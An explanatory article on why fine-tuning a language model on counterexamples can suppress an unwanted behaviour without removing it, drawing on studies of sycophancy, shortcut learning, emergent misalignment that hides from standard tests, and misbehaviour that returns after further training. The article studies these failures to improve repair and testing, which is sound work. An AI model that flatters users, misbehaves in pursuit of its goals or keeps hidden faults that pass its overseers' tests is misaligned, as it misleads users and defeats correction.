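# Why fine-tuning on counterexamples can fail to remove an unwanted behaviour from a language model

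## What are counterexamples in fine-tuning, and what counts as failure?

Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant had a chance to misbehave in pursuit of its goals but did not. The model's rate of misbehaviour in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15% (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

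Developers often try to fix a fault in a language model by fine-tuning it on counterexamples. They collect inputs that bring out the fault, called the target behaviour, write or generate responses without it, and train the model further on these examples. A counterexample is a training example whose input would normally bring out the target behaviour but whose response doesn't show it. This often works. When it doesn't, the explanation depends on what the developer put into the training set and what exactly went wrong afterwards, but people use "counterexample" for several kinds of training data and "failure" for several outcomes.

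In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used "counterexamples" to mean the few items in a dataset on which a misleading regularity fails. A model that relies on such a regularity has learned a shortcut. This is a rule based on some easy feature of the input, called the cue, and it gives the right answer on most of the training data but the wrong one elsewhere. Much of what follows concerns whether a few counterexamples are enough to remove a shortcut from a model.

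### Where fine-tuning sits in training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by predicting a very large amount of text, including fiction and flattery as well as textbooks. The probabilities it has at the end of pretraining are its pretraining prior.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished responses, and each update makes those responses more probable. Preference training uses prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, most often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores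 them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and two shorter stages on selected text, followed by SFT, preference training and then reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to tune the settings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe up to the reinforcement learning, uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for preference training. A batch of 1,000 or 10,000 counterexamples is tiny by comparison, but batches that small sometimes change a behaviour almost completely.

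### Four things that people call counterexamples

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard example of sycophancy in which the cue is the user's stated opinion. A user introduces himself as a professor of mathematics, says he agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446, and asks for the model's opinion. All but the smallest of the Google models in the study rejected such sums nearly every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to agree when the user endorsed them.

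The simplest counterexample is a corrected demonstration, which pairs the professor's message with a response that disagrees. Wei and colleagues built theirs from 17 public language datasets that had nothing to do with arithmetic. They turned each item into a true or false claim, added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with it, and supplied the correct answer. They also removed every claim that the model misjudged when no opinion was present. They reasoned that a model that couldn't judge a claim would learn to guess, because the opinion and the answer would appear randomly related. After this training, the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, with or without the professor's opinion. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with all of them, perhaps because it had never been able to judge the training claims.

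A matched pair adds a control prompt to the counterexample. In the counterexample, the professor agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446, and the model should disagree with him. In the control, he agrees that 1 + 1 = 2, and the model should agree. His endorsement is the same in both, so no rule based only on the endorsement can get both right. The control is meant to stop the model from learning to contradict professors.

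Researchers also pair two versions of a prompt that contain the same claim, one with the opinion and one without it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapted Wei and colleagues' recipe in this way for a small model, SmolLM, with the correct answer as the target in both versions. Sycophancy on 100 test items fell from 24% to 1%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains the model to behave with the cue as it already behaves without it, rather than training it on the correct answer.

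The choice between the two pairings matters because a model can satisfy the with-and-without version by ignoring the user's opinion altogether, even when the user is right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran four varieties of consistency training on two models. They found that hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints naming a wrong one, which a test with only wrong hints would not have shown.

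A preference pair puts the target behaviour itself into the training data. The prompt is again the professor's message, the better response disagrees with it, and the worse one agrees. The model learns whatever difference there is between the two responses, and developers do not always know what that is. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after preference training, although they found no overt case of this behaviour in the preference data. In a large part of that data, a bigger, more sycophantic model had written all the better responses and a smaller, less sycophantic one had written all the worse ones. When the researchers trained on pairs of that kind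 with the labels reversed, the rate dropped to 0.6%. So a preference pair works as a counterexample to sycophancy only if the better response is less sycophantic than the worse one.

The last type of example is a bad response with a warning attached, such as a text in which an assistant agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446, under a note saying that this is a mistake. A human reader may see a lesson in what to avoid, but SFT trains the model to produce the text, including the bad response. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code labelled as code not to use, and 76.7% of its outputs on test prompts were then insecure. The figure was 83.3% after fine-tuning on the same kind of code without warnings, and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. By the definition above, a bad response with a warning is not a counterexample, because the target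 behaviour is part of what the model learns to write.

### Clean data is something else

Developers often try to repair a model with general good examples, such as polite answers, correct sums and ordinary recipes. These clean data contain neither the target behaviour nor its cue, so training on them doesn't penalise a shortcut that relies on the cue. For example, a model that follows the user's opinion if there is one, and otherwise works out the answer, will score perfectly on sums where the user gives no opinion.

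Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that standard test results can be misleading. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case code with undisclosed security holes. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, it gave bad answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the insecure code data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

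Adding the chat data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 examples, the rate under the coding instruction was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the instruction but still low. Neither result is evidence against using counterexamples, because the models had seen none. No example in the chat data paired a coding prompt with good behaviour.

### Three kinds of failure

With real counterexamples in the training set, SFT still acts on the target behaviour only indirectly. For a prompt *x* and a response made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces is

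loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the tokens of the supplied response as targets. It lowers the probability of agreeing with the professor indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any gain for the right answer must come from other responses. This works nearly as well as a penalty when the model has to pick between "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". But a model writing freely can agree with a professor in countless ways, and the training examples contain none of them, so none is penalised directly. Preference training and reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability of a bad response, provided that one appears in the preference pairs or in the model's own attempts.

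**The model does not fit the counterexamples.** It still shows the target behaviour on the prompts it was trained on. Running those prompts again after training can reveal this, but the check is easy to neglect when the average loss looks good. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for ten SFT datasets. They recast each training example as a multiple-choice question, put it to the fine-tuned model repeatedly, and counted it as unlearned if the model chose the trained response in fewer than a fifth of the runs. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned after training had converged. This figure should not be taken as the expected failure rate for counterexamples, because the datasets were general and the model chose responses rather than writing them. The same check can still be used on counterexamples, and one of the five causes that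 Xue and colleagues identify also applies to them, namely a confident belief from pretraining that contradicts the training example.

**The model fits the counterexamples and does not generalise.** It behaves correctly on the training prompts but not on new ones, which may differ in subject, wording or just layout. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, every training hint came before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four training methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. Identifying this failure requires testing the model on both the training prompts and new ones. A result on new prompts alone, like the 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, could come from a model that never fitted its training transcripts or from one that fitted them perfectly.

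**The model passes ordinary tests, but the behaviour can still return.** To detect this, testers have to train the model further, interfere with its internal workings, or write a prompt that imitates the data that caused the original fault, because asking new questions is not enough.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, took the first route. They first trained the unwanted behaviour into the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which carried a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer. Afterwards, when they added a cue to questions the model answered correctly without one, it switched to the cued option 70.3% of the time. SFT on 1,000 counterexamples, which kept the cue but gave a correct, properly reasoned answer, reduced this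 to 5.9% on held-out questions. They then retrained the repaired model on 2,000 examples of the old behaviour, which raised the rate to 35.5%. In a separate run, they trained the repaired model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cues, which raised the rate to 11.1%.

The rebound to 35.5% is larger than the rise to 11.1% but arguably weaker evidence. A similar amount of such data had raised the original model from 26.1% to 70.3%, so much of the rebound could be new learning. The rise to 11.1% is harder to dismiss because the reasoning examples were not meant to teach cue-following. However, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, went through the same treatment and moved only from 3.9% to 4.5% after the unrelated training, which is within the noise.

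Results like these are the reason to distinguish suppression from removal. Suppression means that the target behaviour no longer appears on the tested inputs, while removal means that it appears on no relevant input and that the computation behind it is gone or unused. Passing a test can establish only suppression, so evidence about removal has to come partly from inside the model. Most of that evidence so far is against removal. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that replacing a fine-tuned model's activations with its base model's partway through the network makes it revert to the base model's behaviour, including sycophancy.

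If nobody will retrain a model, suppressing the behaviour on a broad enough range of inputs may be all that a developer needs. This may not be enough for open-weight models, because other people often fine-tune them after release. The distinction between a failure to generalise and a dormant behaviour also depends partly on which tests count as ordinary. GPT-4o's bad answers under the Python instruction look like a hidden fault to a developer who tests only with plain questions, but a developer whose standard tests include coding prompts would see them straight away and call them poor generalisation.

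## What does training on the right answer do to the wrong one?

For a single token, we can work out by hand how SFT indirectly affects a wrong answer, and the calculation explains several ways that answer can persist.

A language model gives every possible next token a score *z*, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). With *y* for the trained token, the SFT loss at that position is:

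loss = −log *p*ᵧ = −*z*ᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is *p*ᵧ − 1 for the trained token and *p*ₖ for every other token *k*. An update moves each score against its gradient, so the trained token's score rises in proportion to 1 − *p*ᵧ, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose the professor from the earlier example endorses his false sum, and the model agrees with probability 0.90, disagrees with probability 0.06 and does something else with probability 0.04. Assume each of these responses is a single token. The developer trains the model to disagree by applying one update of step size 1 directly to the scores.

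| Answer | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (bad) | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.66 |
| Disagree (good) | 0.06 | −0.94 | +0.94 | 0.28 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Agreeing with the error becomes much less likely, because training pushes down hardest on the most likely wrong answer. The score for "something else" also falls, but by much less, so its probability rises. The wrong answers become less likely as a group, but any one of them can still become more likely. That is a problem if "something else" includes another form of the fault, such as praising the professor's insight without correcting the sum.

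### Why the push fades

A second identical update raises the good answer's probability to 0.58, and a third raises it to 0.74. By then, the upward push on its score has fallen from 0.94 to 0.26. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats the gap between the model's prediction and the training target as the source of a force on the model. As the model fits the example better, the gap and the force shrink toward zero.

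The last few percentage points of the bad answer's probability are therefore slow to disappear. If there are only two possible answers, and the bad one has a small probability *b*, each update of this size raises 1/*b* by about 2. Getting from 10% to 1% takes about 45 updates, and getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 more. Real training runs won't match these counts, since they update weights rather than scores and their optimisers rescale the gradients. Still, the loss only falls from about 0.010 to about 0.001 as the good answer's probability rises from 99% to 99.9%, so a tenfold cut in the bad answer's probability barely shows in the training curve.

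A model can fit a batch of counterexamples by learning the intended rule, which generalises to new prompts, or by memorising the individual prompts. Either way, the gradient is then close to zero, so further passes over the same examples do little to teach the rule to a model that has memorised the prompts.

### What the training data never touch

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens in the dataset rather than from tokens it has generated itself, which is called teacher forcing. A counterexample that begins "I disagree, because the sum is 2" therefore does not train the model on what to write after "I agree". If the trained model still starts with "I agree", any change in what it writes next has to come from generalisation.

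Something similar happens with features of the input, and in a linear model the result is exact. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, state it as a lemma and credit it to Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Take a model with two input features and the output

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ is the cue for a shortcut and *x*₂ is a feature that really does predict the answer. With the squared-error loss (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², where *y* is now the correct output, the gradient on the first weight is

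2(*f*(*x*) − *y*)*x*₁.

If *x*₁ is zero in every fine-tuning example, this gradient is zero however wrong the model is, so the weight *w*₁ keeps its pretrained value. The model can fit the fine-tuning data perfectly and still have the shortcut when the cue next appears. The same holds for the SFT loss in a linear model, because there too the gradient on a weight is the gradient on the score multiplied by the input feature.

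The algebra that explains why clean data is weak also applies to counterexamples. In the linear model, training on a batch of professors who endorse false sums has no effect on the response to a separate cue, such as a user who threatens to complain. The fine-tuning data may also introduce a new shortcut, which could be the format of the counterexamples. Roh and colleagues point out that the model then has both the old shortcut and the new one. When they fine-tuned a pretrained language model to recommend films and products, it did worse on data unlike the fine-tuning set than either the original model or a model trained from scratch on the same data.

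In real networks, unlike in the lemma, features share weights, so training on inputs without the cue can still change what the model does when the cue is present. Weight decay, a common training setting, also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, even those that get no gradient.

Xue, Yang and colleagues tested how much of the result holds in an image classifier. They trained a network to put tigers and tulips in one class and leopards and tractors in the other, then fine-tuned it on tigers and leopards alone. After 400 passes through the data, it still classified tulips with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then replaced the right half of some tiger and leopard pictures with half a tulip. Tulips now appeared equally often in both classes, so they no longer helped predict the class, and accuracy on them fell to the level of guessing. Accuracy on tractors,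 which were still absent from the fine-tuning data, stayed fairly high.

Their results on a larger classifier are more mixed. It had learned to recognise cigarette lighters partly by their flames, and identified 76.9% of lighters with a flame but only 13.9% of those without. The researchers removed the images most likely to contain flames from the data and fine-tuned the classifier on the rest. By the lemma, the influence of flames should not have changed. Instead, accuracy fell to 43.6% on lighters with a flame and rose to 26.4% on those without, which cut the gap from 63 percentage points to 17. A diagnostic tool still linked the model's errors on lighters to missing flames, together with other features.

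The same classifier recognised Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, partly by their collars. Fine-tuning without this cue left the gap between dogs with and without collars almost unchanged, at about 43 points. The lemma doesn't explain why flames lost influence but collars did not.

Language models can also depart from the linear result. For example, further training on ordinary chat removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers under a coding instruction. The linear result is best treated as a reason not to rely on such spillover, which depends on how the network happens to share its weights.

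Including the cue in the training data is not enough either if it always appears with the same label. Xue, Yang and colleagues removed every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people from the training data of a toxicity classifier. The classifier then correctly labelled only 17.9% of the non-toxic comments in the test set that mentioned Black people. Fine-tuning on more data with the same gap raised this to 21.8%. They then blended the model's internal representations of toxic comments that mentioned Black people into those of other comments, which kept their original labels. This created artificial counterexamples that combined the mention with a non-toxic label, and accuracy rose to 62.8%.

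### How the wrong answer can gain

Sharing weights can also work against the developer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how one update on a training example changes the log probability of some other response. To a first approximation, the change is

Δ log *p*(other response) ≈ −η · *A* · *K* · *G*.

Here η is the step size and *G* is the gradient on the scores for the training example, as in the table above. *K* measures how similar the two examples are to the model, meaning how much a weight change made for one also moves the scores for the other. *A* accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It considers only the first token of the response because the calculation for a whole sequence is much more complicated.

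*K* is often large for a good and a bad response to the same prompt, because they share a language, a topic and a helpful tone, and may share their first sentence. Suppose that both answers to the professor begin "Thank you for your question", and that fine-tuning raises the probability of this opening from 1% to 50%. As in the table, the probability of agreeing at the next token falls from 90% to 66%. The probability of the opening followed by agreement still rises, from 0.9% (0.01 × 0.90) to 33% (0.50 × 0.66).

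This bad response is now about 37 times as likely, even though the model is less likely to agree once it has written the opening. If it also used to agree 90% of the time after other openings, and the update lowered that rate too, it now agrees less often overall. The probability of one bad response is a poor measure of how often the model shows the target behaviour, because many other responses show it too.

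That distinction matters for a measurement that *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) uses to argue for adding a penalty on bad responses to the SFT loss. Hong, Lee and Thorne took conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on the chosen responses only. The log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

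Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which has no term penalising tokens other than the trained one. That explanation is incomplete, because the gradient does lower the score of every other token at each position in the training response. But SFT doesn't penalise the rejected response as a whole. Most of that response's tokens follow earlier words that the training response doesn't contain, so wording and style shared by the two responses can raise the probability of those tokens with nothing to offset the increase.

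Hong and colleagues showed that training on good responses can make specific bad ones more likely. They measured the probability of fixed texts and didn't count faults in what the model wrote, so we can't conclude that the model behaved worse. Also, "rejected" in this dataset means only that someone preferred the other response, which may have been nearly as bad.

A later study, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), tracked the log probabilities of better and worse programs, averaged over 500 examples, during SFT on the better ones. The better programs became steadily more probable, and the study reports that the model's confidence in the worse ones fell. It attributes the fall to the fact that probabilities must sum to one. That can't be the whole explanation, because any single program has such a tiny share of the total probability that the better and worse programs could both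 have become more probable.

Ren offers a way to reconcile the two results. He fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses, and tracked the probability of several kinds of alternative response to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the trained responses rose throughout. The probability of rephrasings and other similar responses rose at first and then fell, while that of ungrammatical text fell from the start.

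In his account, training on a response at first makes similar responses more likely too. As the model fits the trained response, this effect fades, and the downward pressure on all other responses makes the similar ones less likely. Ungrammatical text is too dissimilar to get the initial boost. If rejected responses follow the same course, Hong and colleagues' results may show the rise and the code study's results may show the fall, although the two studies also used different kinds of data. I don't know of a test that settles this by varying only the length of training.

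Early training probably changes style more than content. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) separated these effects using generated texts that varied one property at a time. It found that a model's preferences for topic and style shift quickly, mainly at the beginning of a text, while the model learns facts slowly. A bad response in the right style could therefore become more likely before the model has learned what is wrong with it.

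Training for longer is not a safe remedy. Ren also measured how likely the model was to answer one prompt with the response it was trained to give to another. This probability kept rising throughout training, without the later fall. He suggests that this may be one source of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Similarly, a model trained on counterexamples might learn to correct one professor's false sum, then give the same correction to another professor whose sum is right.

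*Preference learning made easy* (2025) analyses SFT on responses that the developer has selected for quality. It shows theoretically that a lower SFT loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, which is how often people or another judge would prefer the new model's response to the original's. When the candidate responses come from the original model, the possible gain also depends on how much they differ in quality. If that model agrees with the professor every time, the developer has no good responses to select and must get them elsewhere.

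### What a remaining 1% means in use

Suppose that fine-tuning does bring the target behaviour down to 1% of responses. If a model shows a fault with probability *p* in each response, and the responses are independent, the probability of at least one fault in *n* responses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *n* = 100, this comes to about 63% for *p* = 0.01 and about 10% for *p* = 0.001. GPT-OSS-20B reached a rate of 5.9% after training on counterexamples. At that rate, a model would follow a wrong cue at least once in about 70% of runs of 20 such questions.

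Small tests can miss a residual rate of this size. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests with no failures.

Whether an unlikely token appears also depends on how the system picks tokens. Many systems sample at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 1% comes up about once in a hundred tries. A system that always picks the most probable token will never pick that one at that point. A developer who tests with the most probable token but deploys with random sampling can therefore see no failures in testing and still get occasional ones in use.

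Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of failing, or that one prompt in a hundred fails every time. If a user sends the same prompt 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. The second model is safer for most users, but anyone who finds a bad prompt can reproduce the failure every time.

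In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures in deployments with up to a thousand times as many queries as the test.

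## How many counterexamples does it take to displace a shortcut?

In the experiments below, the share of counterexamples needed ranges from none to half of the training set, depending largely on how easily the model can detect the feature it should use compared with the cue it should ignore. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models with fewer than a billion parameters. In nearly all of them, the training set contained both the examples that teach the shortcut and the counterexamples, whereas a developer repairing a finished model has to displace a shortcut the model has already learned. The percentages therefore don't carry over directly to repairs, though the reasons behind them probably do.

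### A shortcut that is right nine times in ten

The best-studied case comes from natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

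The standard training set for this task, MNLI, has 392,702 examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 on which the shortcut gives the right answer and 261 on which it fails. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by making an exception for negation and otherwise keeping the shortcut. That leaves 128 examples, about one in 3,000 of the training set, as evidence against the shortcut itself.

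McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out which rule a model has learned. In all 30,000 of its sentence pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, it mostly scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT does well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it seems to have had the information and not used it. People recruited online did about equally well on both halves of HANS, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

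When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. The gains were less consistent when they withheld some sentence types from the added examples. BERT handled withheld sentences that opened with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But in one run, the only passive premises added were ones that didn't entail the hypothesis, and BERT then misclassified every passive premise that did. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the counterexamples, which was to assume that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

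### Measuring how easy a feature is to use

A model can choose an unreliable cue over a rule that is always right, even when it can detect both. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the choice depends on how extractable each feature is, meaning how easily a model can learn to detect it, and on how much evidence the training data contain against the cue.

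Their set-up fits the earlier example of the professor if the task is to say whether a claim is true and the cue is the user's endorsement.

| | User endorses the claim | User does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Cue and rule both say "true" | Only the rule says "true" |
| Claim is false | Only the cue says "true" | Cue and rule both say "false" |

If the training data contain only true claims that users endorse and false claims that they don't, the cue and the rule fit equally well. Lovering and colleagues used counterexamples they call spurious-only, in which the cue is present and the intended feature is absent. Here, that would be a false claim that the user endorses. They varied the share of these examples and never trained on the opposite case, which here would be a true claim that the user doesn't endorse.

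They measured extractability by description length, a quantity from information theory. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a list of sentences, but only the sender knows which of them contain the feature. The sender transmits these labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability *p* then costs −log₂ *p* bits, so the total is

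description length = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(labelᵢ | sentenceᵢ, labels in earlier blocks).

In the first block, the classifier has no earlier examples to learn from, so each label takes one bit to encode. Later, a label correctly predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.015 bits. A feature therefore has a shorter description if the classifier learns it from a few examples than if it needs thousands, even if it ends up equally accurate in both cases. Lovering and colleagues divided the description length of the cue by that of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

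The first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which had a description about a thousand times as long as the cue's, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

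The main experiment used 20 sets of generated English sentences, which pretrained models had to classify as grammatical or not. One set concerned the word "ever", which needs a suitable negative context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. A model using the shortcut of checking for a negation would accept both. For each set, the researchers raised the share of counterexamples in steps from zero to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model classified the sentences almost perfectly.

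The easier the intended feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a similar model pretrained on more text), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the intended feature was clearly easier than the cue, models learned the right rule without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when nothing competed with it, so an inability to learn the features doesn't explain their failures.

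This is good evidence that extractability matters, but Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal. For RoBERTa, the description length of the cue alone predicted the result about as well as the ratio did. Their measure of extractability is also partly circular. To estimate it for a grammatical feature, they trained a classifier to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is close to the task whose difficulty they wanted to predict. On the number sequences, though, they could also measure the intended feature without the cue present, and both methods ranked the features in the same order.

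Research on images suggests the same. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two image features predicted the label equally well. After training, the network typically favoured the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

If extractability determines how many counterexamples a model needs, pretraining should change that number. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by pretraining 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and comparing them with the public version, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion.

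They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every negative example had neither. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples that had only one of the two features, always labelled according to the grammatical one. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, they included both kinds of mismatch, "the" without the "-ing" verb and the "-ing" verb without "the".

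| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples per 10,000 at which grammar overtook the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already close to the tipping point at 0 |

Models with little pretraining could usually detect the grammatical features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on a single feature with no competing cue, most did nearly perfectly. The exceptions were two of the four grammatical features in models pretrained on less than 100 million words, and the researchers excluded runs that failed this test from the comparison. Models needed much more pretraining before they tended to use grammar when a superficial feature would work just as well.

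The table averages over large differences between cues. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. The amount of text may not explain the whole trend, because the researchers also allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets.

### A few hundred examples in a large dataset

Later models did better on HANS than BERT had at first. Tu and colleagues found that this improvement depended largely on counterexamples in MNLI, rather than on an ability to reason about unfamiliar sentence patterns. Always predicting entailment scores 50% on HANS as a whole. In their runs, a BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, the pretrained version 62.5%, and the larger of two RoBERTa models 77.1%. They then removed non-entailed examples from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once enough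 were gone, most of the pretrained models fell to about 50%. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference.

So the pretrained models had been learning from the few counterexamples already in MNLI. Tu and colleagues count 727 with complete overlap and McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably because the two teams used different matching rules. Either count is less than 0.2% of the data.

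Training for longer also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on counterexamples in the training set took more than 15 passes to approach zero. There were so few counterexamples that the average loss hardly reflected how well the model fitted them. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy levels off can therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples. But as discussed earlier, long training can also lead the model to give a learned answer to the wrong prompt, so developers need to track the counterexamples and their controls separately.

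A similar number of counterexamples helped much less in another task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The shortcut is to say yes whenever both questions contain the same words. The training set has 247 counterexamples, yet pretrained models scored only 36% to 43% on a test set made to defeat the shortcut, about the same as a model without pretraining.

The patterns in the Quora questions are harder to learn than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the Quora questions. HANS uses short sentences built from a small set of templates, whereas the Quora questions are longer, and the two questions in a pair often differ only in the positions of two words.

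Training BERT on related datasets alongside the Quora data raised its score on the Quora test from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora training data lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples instead lowered it only to 44.3%. The related data had mainly helped the model learn more from the counterexamples, so it could not replace them.

### Memorising the exceptions

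A model can also fit every counterexample and still use the shortcut everywhere else. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed this with image classifiers. One task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people were women, so blond men were the counterexamples to the shortcut of judging hair colour by gender.

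The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally in training. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on new pictures from the group it classified worst. The larger networks classified every training picture correctly, including every blond man, but their error rate on new pictures from their worst group was above 60%.

The proposed explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires the network to memorise fewer examples. Suppose a training set has 3,000 examples, of which 300 are counterexamples, and the intended feature is hard to read and gives the wrong answer on 20% of the examples. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the 300 counterexamples, while one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise 600 examples, so training favours the shortcut. A small network can't memorise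 either set, so it has to find a pattern that works reasonably well on both the counterexamples and the other examples.

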